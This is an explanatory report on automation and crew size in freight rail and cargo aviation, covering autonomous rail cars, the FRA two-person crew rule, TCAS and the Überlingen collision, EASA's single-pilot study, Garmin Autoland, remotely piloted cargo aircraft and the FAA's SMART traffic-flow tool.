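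The mine's line doesn't connect to the national rail network, so the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) doesn't regulate it. The service is commercial and on course to carry a million tons a year, but it doesn't show that the cars would satisfy the rules for a public railroad.

Intramotev wants to build a safety and performance record for the Federal Railroad Administration by running autonomous rail cars in Columbia, Missouri. The city owns a short railroad with two locomotives, built in 1965 and 1979. A $16 million federal grant will pay for two Intramotev cars and for track work, according to Progressive Railroading's *Intramotev to develop first federally regulated case for autonomous rail cars*. The first car should arrive in early to mid 2027 and move freight between a yard and local customers. The second will also help spread ballast for 36,000 new ties. The grant doesn't certify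 the cars as safe, and the company has not yet published who will supervise them or from where.

Parallel Systems, based in Los Angeles, uses two small battery-powered vehicles to carry each container. Several pairs can travel as a platoon without being coupled, because each vehicle receives commands to move with the others. The prototype runs at up to 25 mph.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Program Approval* (2025) allows Parallel to test the vehicles in seven phases on 160 miles of track in central Georgia. Qualified staff operate them with hand-held controls or from a dispatch centre. Every control device must have an emergency stop, and the vehicles must brake automatically if they lose contact with the operator for too long. There must also be a safe way to move a vehicle that breaks down. A flagger must protect every crossing, so for now the vehicles need more people than an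 ordinary train.

The tests must also show that the vehicles "shunt" the track, meaning that their wheels and axles connect the two rails electrically. Many crossings detect a train this way. A light vehicle may make poor contact with rusty rails, and the gates might then stay up as it approaches. A heavy ore train is much less likely to have this problem.

In the first phase, a Parallel Systems vehicle covered a total of 90 miles on a two-mile section of track, according to Stagl (2025), *G&W, Parallel Systems begin second round of autonomous vehicle tests*. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) then approved a second phase on a stretch with 43 crossings. Later phases add remote supervision, ordinary trains on the same line and finally platoons. Each of these phases needs the FRA's written approval.

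The Los Angeles Times article *Parallel Systems Raises $100M Series C to Commercialize Its Autonomous Freight Rail* (2026), based on information from the company, refers to "live commercial deployment under regulatory test approval". The word "commercial" overstates this, because the approval is for testing and suspends particular safety rules only for that purpose. SMART-TD, a union that represents many conductors, objected even to the tests, which it considers dangerous for railroad workers and the public.

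### Trials in Europe and China

In 2026, a German research project called AutomatedTrain ran a train automatically on the open rail network. The Romanian news site Realitatea reports that the train ran its own checks, left its depot, drove to the station where its service would begin, detected obstacles on the way and later parked itself. Siemens Mobility and the national railway, Deutsche Bahn, led the project. Onboard sensors and a detailed digital map supplemented the European Train Control System (ETCS), and the system is designed to bring the train to a safe state if something fails.

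The train was a Mireo, a light passenger train that can stop much sooner than a loaded freight train. It was running as a demonstration, and the partners must still agree on technical standards and then obtain authorisation before such trains can enter regular service.

Most trials of automated freight trains have kept a driver on board. In 2018 a freight locomotive ran under automatic control at GoA 2, with a driver in the cab, on the Betuweroute, a Dutch freight line between Rotterdam and Germany. China's Shuohuang coal railway has also tried automatic driving on heavy trains with a driver present. These trials show that software can handle a heavy train on a main line, but they provide little evidence about running without a driver, because the driver was there to deal with anything the software missed.

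### What a crew does when something goes wrong

Lidar that works well on a truck does not detect objects far enough ahead for a heavy train. Aurora's lidar reaches about 450 metres, but the loaded train in the earlier braking example needed about 1.7 km to stop from 50 mph. If that train started braking 450 metres from a stalled car, it would hit the car at about 43 mph. To stop in time, it could travel no faster than 26 mph.

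An engineer can't stop the train within 450 metres either, so requiring onboard sensors to detect obstacles beyond braking distance would hold the software to a higher standard than the person it replaces. But an engineer can sound the horn at someone on the track, and can tell afterwards whether the train hit a branch or a person. The crew can then call an ambulance, give first aid and warn other trains. A crewless train needs sensors that can distinguish hitting a branch from hitting a person, and someone close enough to help.

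Ordinary breakdowns are also harder to handle without a crew. If a coupling breaks, both halves of the train stop, and on an American freight train the conductor walks back to find the break. The part that usually needs replacing, a steel jaw called a knuckle, weighs about 80 pounds. Walking the length of a three-mile train at 2 mph takes an hour and a half. With nobody on board, a repair crew has to drive to the train first, and on a single-track line every train behind it has to wait. The stopped train may also block several crossings, including the one the repair crew or an ambulance needs.

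Railroads could station more repair crews along the line, but that would use up some of the savings on wages. The expense is justified on AutoHaul because every train carries thousands of tonnes for the same owner. A public railroad might do better to keep one person on board and put others in trucks, each covering several trains. The American debate over crew size is largely about whether that would be safe.

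### The dispute over the second person

In July 2013 a runaway train carrying crude oil derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. Its engineer, who was working alone, had parked it on a slope above the town for the night with too few hand brakes applied. Firefighters later shut down the lead locomotive after it caught fire. With no engine running to maintain the air pressure, the air brakes slowly released and the train rolled into town.

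Canada's investigators could not conclude that another crew member would have prevented the accident, though a second person might have set more hand brakes or noticed that too few were set. The accident is therefore weaker evidence for two-person crews than its prominence in the debate suggests.

The FRA proposed a two-person rule in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, when it said its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. A federal court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. The agency then adopted the present rule in April 2024, after receiving about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* describes it as requiring two workers on every freight train, but the rule has exemptions and allows one-person crews on these terms:

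| Railroad | Running one-person crews for at least two years before the rule | New one-person service without hazardous materials | New one-person service with hazardous materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest (Class I) | FRA approval | FRA approval | FRA approval |
| Regional and short line | Notice to the FRA | Notice to the FRA | FRA approval |

To get approval, a railroad must submit a risk assessment and show that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two. It must then report safety data every year. Railroads that only give notice must still adopt certain safety rules and fit the lead locomotive with an alertness alarm.

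Six railroads and two trade groups challenged the rule in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit and lost by two votes to one. The decision, *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (11 August 2026), sets out the agency's reasons for the rule. A second person can apply hand brakes and investigate faults while the engineer stays with the locomotive. They can also catch the engineer's mistakes, or take over if the engineer falls ill. The unions make similar arguments, and crew members sent the agency first-hand accounts of close calls that two people had resolved together.

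The FRA also pointed out that some trains are now nearly three miles long. That is a good reason for caution, because faults on a longer train are harder to reach. The agency also cited a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022, but this is a poor argument for a second crew member, since most trains already had two people on board while the rate was rising.

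Railroads say there is no evidence that two-person crews are safer than one-person crews. They cite a study that the Association of American Railroads commissioned from the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, summarised in FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. (Despite that headline, the court rejected the challenge.) The railroads also complained that the FRA had not considered the rule's labour costs.

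As the agency's critics say, the accident data don't prove its case, but they don't prove the critics' case either. Serious accidents are rare, and American one-person crews have worked mostly on small railroads. If there were two accidents per million train miles, one-person crews would have to run about 70 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting a rate 25% higher. They would also have to run those miles on comparable trains, since the record of ten-car trains on a short line reveals little about the safety of a three-mile train. The court held that the agency could act without such data as long as its reasoning was sound. It did not rule on whether two-person crews have fewer accidents.

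The Trump administration defended the rule in court, according to the engineers' union, BLET, so the dispute doesn't strictly follow party lines. In September 2026, railroad groups asked the full court to rehear the case, Curley (2026) reported in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*. Republicans had introduced a bill to repeal the rule a year earlier, according to Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025).

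Georgia Central, one of the two lines in the Parallel Systems test, has asked the FRA to approve one-person crews on two of its routes, according to PRIA (2026), a service that summarises federal notices. First Coast Railroad has made a similar request. If the FRA approves the requests, the annual reports will supply some of the missing data on one-person crews, though only for small railroads.

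## How much of a cargo flight is automated, and could it fly with one pilot or none?

On a long cargo flight, software usually steers the aircraft and sets the engine power from soon after take-off until shortly before landing. Two pilots decide what the software should do, talk to air traffic controllers, and take over when it fails. Small cargo aircraft already fly with one pilot, but nobody has yet shown that one pilot would be as safe as two on large cargo aircraft.

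### From gate to gate

Three systems do most of the routine flying. The flight management system is a computer that holds the route and calculates economical speeds and altitudes. The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to follow that route, or to hold a heading or altitude that the pilots select. The autothrottle adjusts the engine power. On a large freighter such as a Boeing 767, they typically divide the work with the pilots like this:

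| Stage | What the software does | What the pilots do |
|---|---|---|
| At the gate | Calculates speeds, fuel use and arrival time | Check the aircraft, weather and fuel, enter the route and weight |
| Taxi | Little | Steer, brake and follow the controller's instructions |
| Take-off | Sets the engine power | Steer, lift the nose, decide whether to abandon the take-off |
| Climb | Follows the route and manages speed | Raise the wheels and flaps, select each altitude the controller allows |
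| Cruise | Holds altitude, speed and course | Watch fuel, weather and equipment, plan for diversions |
| Descent | Calculates when to descend and follows the path | Choose the approach, select altitudes, extend the flaps and wheels |
| Landing | Can land the aircraft at suitable airports | Usually land by hand, decide whether to land or climb away |

The calculations are correct only if the pilots enter the right data. In 2004 a Boeing 747 freighter crashed on take-off from Halifax, Canada, killing all seven people on board. Canadian investigators concluded that the crew had probably calculated the take-off speeds and power using the aircraft's weight from its previous flight. Pilots check each other's entries to catch this kind of mistake.

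If something fails during take-off, the captain has a second or two to decide whether to stop. Above a speed calculated beforehand, perhaps 150 knots, there isn't enough runway left to stop, and the aircraft normally has to take off even with a failed engine. Software could do more at this stage. A photograph in FLYER, a British aviation magazine, shows an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while two pilots held their hands near the controls. Airlines don't normally operate this way.

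The flight management system also calculates where the descent should begin, but the autopilot generally keeps the aircraft at its cruising altitude until a pilot gets the controller's permission to descend and selects a lower altitude. If the controller wants the aircraft to leave its planned route to stay behind slower traffic, a pilot turns a knob to select the new heading.

Pilots use automatic landing mainly in fog. The aircraft follows two radio beams from the runway, one marking its centreline and the other the correct angle of descent. Close to the ground, the software raises the nose and reduces power, and after touchdown it keeps the aircraft on the centreline. Pilots still have to choose the runway, set up the approach and lower the wheels. The airport needs suitable equipment, and the wind can't be too strong.

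### What happens when the sensors disagree?

An airliner typically measures its airspeed in three separate places. If the readings are 270, 272 and 190 knots, the computers can reject the 190 and continue. But if ice blocks two of the probes in the same way, the readings might be 190, 192 and 270, and the same rule would reject the only correct one. This is a common-mode failure, like the shared software bug in a truck's brake controllers.

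When the computers can't determine which reading is right, the autopilot and autothrottle disconnect. On many modern airliners, the flight controls also lose some of the protections that normally prevent a stall, because those protections depend on the same sensors. Losing this automation can be safer than letting it act on false data. If the airspeed reading were falsely high, for example, software might raise the nose and cut the power until the aircraft stalled.

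Pilots can keep flying without reliable airspeed readings. They set a nose angle and engine power that should produce a safe speed, then compare the instruments to find the faulty one. This works if they recognise the problem quickly, but they have to start while alarms are sounding and some instruments are wrong. In 2009, the crew of Air France 447 lost control after the autopilot disconnected and left them to fly with unreliable airspeed readings. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software acted on data from a single faulty sensor.

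### How TCAS decides when to act

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of controllers. It sends radio signals to the transponders on nearby aircraft and uses their replies to find each aircraft's distance, altitude and closing speed. From these it estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

Above 20,000 feet, the collision avoidance system TCAS warns the crew when another aircraft is less than 48 seconds from its closest approach, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft are likely to pass too close vertically, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. Two aircraft closing head-on at 900 knots would get the warning 12 nautical miles apart and the instruction at 8.75.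 An aircraft gaining on another at 50 knots would be only half a mile away at 35 seconds, so TCAS also uses a minimum distance for slow encounters.

Pilots shouldn't manoeuvre on the first warning, because the traffic display isn't precise enough. They look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. If an instruction follows, they should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. In the remaining 30 seconds each aircraft climbs or descends about 750 feet, so two that started at the same altitude pass about 1,500 feet apart. If only one crew responds, and takes 15 seconds to do it, the gap is about 500 feet.

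Newer software called ACAS X chooses its instructions using a large table that engineers calculate in advance, rather than relying on fixed time limits. Reliable Robotics, a California company that is developing uncrewed cargo aircraft, describes it as an improvement on the TCAS II equipment in most airliners. For each combination of positions and speeds, the table gives the expected penalty for every possible instruction, including waiting another second for better information. The penalty is very high for a collision and low for an unnecessary alert.

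For example, if the designers treat a collision as 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary alert, an instruction is worth issuing once it reduces the chance of collision by more than one in 10,000, unless waiting would be better. This should mean fewer needless alerts. But nobody can check a table of millions of numbers by reading it, so engineers have to rely more on simulated encounters.

### Why pilots follow TCAS over the controller

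On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL Boeing 757 freighter and a Russian Tupolev 154 airliner were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. Their paths crossed at right angles, and they were closing at just over 700 knots. The Swiss controller responsible for both noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

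Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the freighter to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Tupolev had already started descending, and its crew continued down as the controller had told them to. The freighter's captain followed TCAS and descended too. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

Either instruction to the Tupolev could have prevented the collision. The Tupolev would have passed above the descending freighter if it had climbed, or below the freighter if the freighter had stayed level. According to the FAA, both crews followed the procedures their airlines had taught them. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller's instructions, while DHL's crews had learned to follow TCAS. The manufacturer's guide was ambiguous and described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control.

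There are good reasons to follow TCAS over the controller. TCAS measures the distance between the aircraft directly and coordinates their manoeuvres, while the controller may not know that TCAS has issued an instruction. The freighter's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction, and the controller missed the message. By the time TCAS acts, normal separation has usually failed, often because of a mistake by a controller or a crew, and there isn't time to discuss which instruction is right.

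In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, now agrees, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page on a pilot's website. In January 2001, two Japan Air Lines jets had nearly collided after a controller confused their flight numbers and one crew followed his instruction instead of TCAS. Japan sent the organisation its recommendations from that incident a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

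The accident also depended on failures on the ground. The controller was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. A late flight into another airport had taken up much of his attention. He didn't know that maintenance had switched off the visual warning of conflicts on his screen, and nobody in the control room noticed an audible one. A controller at Karlsruhe in Germany saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

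The number of people in each cockpit made less difference than one might expect. The Tupolev had a flight crew of five, but nobody acted when its copilot twice questioned the descent. The freighter's captain was alone when the warning sounded because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. He began descending about two seconds after the instruction, though he took longer than expected to reach the full rate of descent. He was late reporting to the controller, partly because he was doing both pilots' jobs and partly because the radio channel was busy.

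### The case for fewer pilots

In the 1950s an airliner might have had a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better equipment replaced the last three, and supporters of smaller crews see a single pilot as the next step. They argue that little happens during a long cruise, that airlines would save on wages and training, and that smaller crews would ease a pilot shortage, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* (in Bosnian).

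There are two main proposals for flying with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would handle take-off and landing but take turns resting during the cruise. This could reduce the crew on a long flight from three or four pilots to two. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole flight. This is much harder to make safe because there would be no resting pilot to wake if the one flying needed help.

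In 2017, Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault approached EASA, the European aviation regulator, about single-pilot flying. Airbus then worked with Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, which aimed to have one pilot in the cockpit for most of a long-haul flight by 2025. Lufthansa also ran trials but had no plans to adopt the practice. Both airlines carry freight as well as passengers, but the large all-cargo airlines have been less prominent in the debate.

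A possible reason to reduce crews on cargo flights first is that freighters carry no passengers. In 2018 the US Congress considered funding research on single-pilot cargo aircraft, but dropped the idea after pilots' unions objected. The Überlingen collision is a strong argument against holding cargo flights to a lower standard, because the freighter carried only two people but 69 died on the other aircraft.

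### What did EASA's study test?

EASA hired outside researchers to find out whether extended single-pilot cruise could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared the two arrangements in situations ranging from a routine radio call to an engine failure. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of European pilots, and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and waking up, and the other used an A350 simulator to study normal flying and equipment failures.

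In the simulator experiments, one pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes, which included time to wake up, recover from grogginess and be briefed before returning to work. The proposed arrangement would leave a pilot alone for much longer than existing European guidance, which lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, followed by 20 minutes to recover.

Rutten and colleagues estimate the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. If that figure is per flight hour, 1,000 flights a day with five single-pilot hours each would have about two such events a year. Falling asleep is a far more common problem. In one experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

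In an older simulation study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a fellow pilot's subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no equipment that could detect it as well as a person. Eye trackers may work poorly with sunglasses, and a computer that checks for illogical inputs has few inputs to check during a quiet cruise. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, which would detect incapacitation after about seven and a half minutes on average, but a cargo flight normally has no cabin crew.

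The autopilot would keep the aircraft flying during such a delay, so incapacitation alone wouldn't usually cause a crash. The greater danger is that something else goes wrong before the second pilot can take over. Research suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

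In the fatigue experiment, pilots rated their workload during the single-pilot period as comfortable or lower. Workload could become high when the aircraft had a complex failure, though this varied considerably between crews. Pilots who called their colleague back early in a medical emergency had less work than those who waited. Calling early requires the pilot to recognise that the problem will grow, which may make this rule harder to teach than it seems.

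The same study found no difference in how crews handled an engine fire after an interrupted rest. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because there were few participants and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews also said they found it difficult to start working together again.

**Cross-checking.** One pilot, handling a medical emergency alone, chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew noticed the mistake only when the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software can catch predictable entry errors, such as a take-off speed that doesn't match the weight, but it is much harder to build software that detects when a pilot has overlooked a better airport. A second pilot can't always prevent a mistake either, as the Tupolev's copilot found, but the study identified no adequate replacement.

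The pilot flying alone must also stay strapped in. The tested period was two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between visits to the toilet.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not find that single-pilot cruise would necessarily cause more accidents. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so the researchers couldn't assess how well these would work. It is reasonable to make the manufacturers prove their case, since they are proposing to remove a safeguard.

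The study also predicted little economic benefit unless regulators extended the limits on how long pilots may work. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, says the proposal is meant to extend those limits.

### The two-pilot rules and the unions

EASA paused its work on new rules for single-pilot operations in June 2025. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency would reconsider only after manufacturers had developed and tested a "smart cockpit" that manages workload, monitors the pilot's health, warns of security threats and has its own safety backups. However, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in the cockpit.

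European rules still require two pilots on all commercial jets and on commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, though some turboprops may fly with one. US rules also require at least two pilots on large airlines' flights, including those of cargo airlines. Smaller operators may fly cargo with one pilot in single-engine turboprops such as the Cessna Caravan, and many do.

The FAA tightened one of the exceptions in September 2026, when it stopped issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* describes missing training records and falsified checks. The agency also found that these jets had about twice the accident rate of some other Citations when both were flown by one pilot. That comparison suggests a problem with these particular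 aircraft or their operators, but it doesn't measure the benefit of a second pilot.

Pilots' unions welcomed EASA's pause. The study supports their main safety concerns, though they also have an interest in keeping the jobs. Tony Lucas, an A330 captain who leads an Australian pilots' association, told Forbes BiH that when things go wrong, they go wrong quite quickly. The international pilots' federation acknowledged in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* that the result was "not a final verdict". Airbus is likely to continue its research, according to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025).

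### When the aircraft lands itself in an emergency

An aircraft that can land itself is one answer to pilot incapacitation. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, does this on light aircraft and some small business jets. By October 2026, it was on more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

A passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button, or it can start itself when the pilot stops responding. It selects an airport, flies there, radios controllers in a synthetic voice and lands. An airliner's automatic landing system does much less, and pilots have to choose the airport and prepare the aircraft first.

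Autoland's first real use was over Colorado on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft Super King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure and the system took control. It sent a message that it would land at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in 19 minutes, and it landed there safely, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. Their company said they chose to leave Autoland in control and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

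The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg reported that the automatic message to controllers initially caused confusion because it mentioned crew incapacitation. Assuming incapacitation was sensible after a loss of pressure, when waiting for proof could kill the pilots. But it also gave controllers the wrong idea of who on board could help.

*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded real-world activation. One success in one attempt is consistent with a success rate as low as 5%, at 95% confidence, so most of the evidence for the system has to come from testing. A large freighter would also be harder to rescue, because it needs a longer runway and over an ocean may be two or three hours from the nearest suitable airport. An automatic system would have to manage any other failures during that time.

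### Cargo aircraft with nobody on board

Reliable Robotics is trying to move the pilot from the cockpit to the ground. It has fitted its automation to a Cessna Caravan, which it flew with nobody aboard in 2023. The system can taxi, take off, fly the route and land while a remote pilot supervises. In 2026 the company demonstrated a remotely piloted Caravan at Albuquerque International Sunport in New Mexico. The FAA didn't say whether a safety pilot was on board, according to AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*.

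Under a federal pilot programme, Reliable Robotics plans cargo flights from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado. It says these would be the first commercial regional cargo service by a large uncrewed aircraft in the United States. In April the company announced that it would begin autonomous cargo operations during 2026. Its chief executive, Robert Rose, later gave a much longer schedule for certification.

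Rose expected approval within 18 to 24 months for a version that keeps a pilot in the cockpit, and said that moving the pilot to the ground could take at least three years, according to UA.News' *Reliable Robotics raises $115 million and surpasses $1 billion valuation*. The two announcements are compatible if the early flights are trials. The FAA has accepted the company's certification plans and the methods it will use to show that it meets the requirements, but the company still has to show that it does.

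The savings are also less obvious than for a large freighter. A Caravan carrying cargo already needs only one pilot, so moving that pilot to the ground doesn't reduce wage costs unless one person can supervise several aircraft or handle more flights in a shift. For example, a remote pilot could supervise a flight to Durango and then one to Santa Fe without waiting for the first aircraft to return.

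Armed forces have another reason to remove pilots, since supply flights can be dangerous. From 2011 to 2014 the US Marines used uncrewed K-MAX helicopters to deliver cargo in Afghanistan. Reliable Robotics has a contract with the US Air Force for automated cargo flights in the Indo-Pacific. Military use can help develop the technology, but an aircraft whose risks are acceptable in a war zone may not be safe enough for routine flights over towns.

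China has tested several large cargo drones. The FH-98, a converted biplane that can carry about 1.5 tonnes, first flew in 2018, and the delivery company SF Express later used it for a trial cargo flight. In 2024 the manufacturer Tengden flew a twin-engine drone that can carry two tonnes. Those payloads are closer to a Caravan's than to a 767 freighter's, which can be more than 50 tonnes.

### Detecting other aircraft and losing the link

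A pilot in a cockpit can look out for aircraft that have no transponder, such as some gliders and old light aircraft, but a remote pilot needs another way to detect them. Reliable Robotics combines ACAS X with its own radar, which it hopes to have certified by the end of 2027. The system is meant to keep the aircraft well clear of other traffic and to avoid a collision if that fails.

Busy airports make this harder because aircraft there routinely fly much closer together than in cruise. Alert limits suited to cruise would produce constant alerts, while looser limits leave less time to avoid a real collision. In tests for the FAA at Hollister, California, Reliable Robotics flew planned encounters and found that ACAS X changed its behaviour near the airport as intended, according to AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing*. Planned encounters help check the design,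 but they can't cover every mistake another pilot might make.

The remote pilot is responsible for the aircraft's safety and must follow controllers' instructions, unlike an Aurora specialist, who only advises a truck. *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System* (Oxford, 2026) describes links through two satellite networks, Iridium and Viasat, with ground radio near airports. Viasat's satellites are about 36,000 km up, so a signal takes at least a quarter of a second to go up and back down, and a command and its confirmation take half a second. That delay matters little when changing altitude but would make landing by hand difficult, so software flies the aircraft.

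A fault in the aircraft's power supply or the control station could still cut off every link. An aircraft can't stop and wait for help, so operators usually give it a plan before take-off for where to go and land if the link fails, and tell controllers the plan. If the link does fail, the transponder broadcasts a lost-link code and controllers move other traffic out of the way.

Collision avoidance has to keep working during this time. Reliable Robotics has described its system both as guiding the remote pilot and as resolving conflicts autonomously. Either could be enough while the link works, but without a link the pilot can't act on the guidance, so the aircraft must be able to carry out the manoeuvre itself.

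## What do air traffic controllers decide, and what does software decide?

Controllers still decide which aircraft climb, turn or wait to stay separated, and software supplies them with positions, warnings and forecasts. When a remotely piloted aircraft loses its link, for example, a controller has to move other traffic out of its way. Software has more influence over flow management, for which the United States began using a new AI tool in September 2026.

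### Minutes ahead and hours ahead

A controller is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. If two airliners are converging at 35,000 feet, the controller might tell one to descend to 34,000, because 1,000 feet of vertical separation is normally enough. The controller has a few minutes to do this and speaks directly to the crew.

Traffic managers handle flow management hours in advance and don't normally talk to pilots. If an airport expects 60 arrivals an hour for three hours but a storm limits it to 40 an hour, 60 flights are waiting by the end, and the last faces a delay of 90 minutes. Waiting at the departure gate is cheaper and safer than circling near the destination.

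Flow management also helps keep aircraft safely apart. If managers underestimate a storm, too many aircraft may arrive in one sector, leaving its controller less time to keep each one clear of the others. A tool for reducing delays can therefore affect safety even if it never sends an instruction to an aircraft.

### What the existing tools do

| Tool | What it does | How far ahead | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
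| Surveillance processing | Combines radar and aircraft position reports into one symbol per aircraft | Present position | Informs |
| Flight-data processing | Holds each planned route and passes it between sectors | Whole flight | Informs, and does some clerical work unprompted |
| Conflict alert | Warns that two aircraft may soon be too close | About two minutes | Informs |
| Conflict prediction | Compares planned routes to find later conflicts | Up to about 20 minutes | Informs, and in some versions recommends |
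| Arrival sequencing | Puts arrivals in order and gives each a target time | Half an hour or more | Recommends |
| Ground-delay software | Calculates a departure time for each delayed flight | Several hours | Assigns times once a manager orders the programme |

Conflict alert mostly extends each aircraft's current path in a straight line, so it may give a false warning about an aircraft that is climbing towards another but will level off 1,000 feet below it. Conflict prediction avoids some of these errors by using the flight plan, but it depends on the wind forecast. A 10-knot error in the forecast wind can shift the predicted position by more than 3 nautical miles over 20 minutes, which is most of the usual 5-mile minimum for horizontal separation. Controllers can also use conflict prediction to test a proposed climb before they approve it.

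Arrival sequencing software might show a controller that a flight 200 nautical miles out should arrive 90 seconds later. The controller chooses whether to achieve this by slowing the flight from 400 knots to about 380 or by giving it a slightly longer route, and can ignore the target if there is a storm in the way.

None of these tools normally changes an aircraft's heading or altitude without a controller's decision. Ground-delay software comes closest to acting by itself, because a manager who approves one programme may delay hundreds of flights without reviewing each one.

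The Department of Transportation wants a common automation platform to replace the separate systems that controllers use. MeriTalk's *Duffy Prioritizes Network, Cloud, and Automation in $50.1B FAA Request* reports that the administration is seeking $7.2 billion for the platform and matching workstations, and that four vendors are competing to build it. A common platform should be easier to maintain and to train people on, but a bug in it could affect every facility.

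### How SMART works

The FAA both regulates American aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. On 21 September 2026, it began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) at the three main Washington-area airports, Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington, according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

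The stated cost of $875 million is for a 12-year contract with Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company. The contract covers both SMART and the replacement for the FAA's ageing traffic flow system, to which SMART is an addition, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*.

The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems and updates its forecasts through the day. SMART uses about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity. It then recommends different routes or departure times.

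FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress about a storm that moved faster than the agency's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's predictions could have helped planners find routes around the storm.

A recommendation passes through several people before it changes a flight. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that specialists in Washington analyse the software's output and send recommendations to the FAA's Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center forwards them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to use them. Airlines can then accept or decline a new route, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). An airline might decline because the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel for the new route.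 Controllers still keep rerouted aircraft apart from other traffic.

According to Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, SMART uses predictive machine learning rather than generative AI. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI" in October, according to Shepardson, in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, but told The Dallas Morning News, in *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport*, that it "uses super intelligence". Some members of Congress worry that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually refers to chatbots inventing facts. A forecasting model is less likely to fail in that way, but it can still be badly wrong about a storm.

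### The assurance that people decide

Both the government and its supplier say that people remain in charge. Duffy said at the launch that a human would always manage American airspace. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, told KUNR that "the machine never makes a decision" (*Do AI and air traffic control mix?*). He said that the software does the calculations, traffic managers judge whether to follow its recommendations, and controllers remain in charge of keeping aircraft apart.

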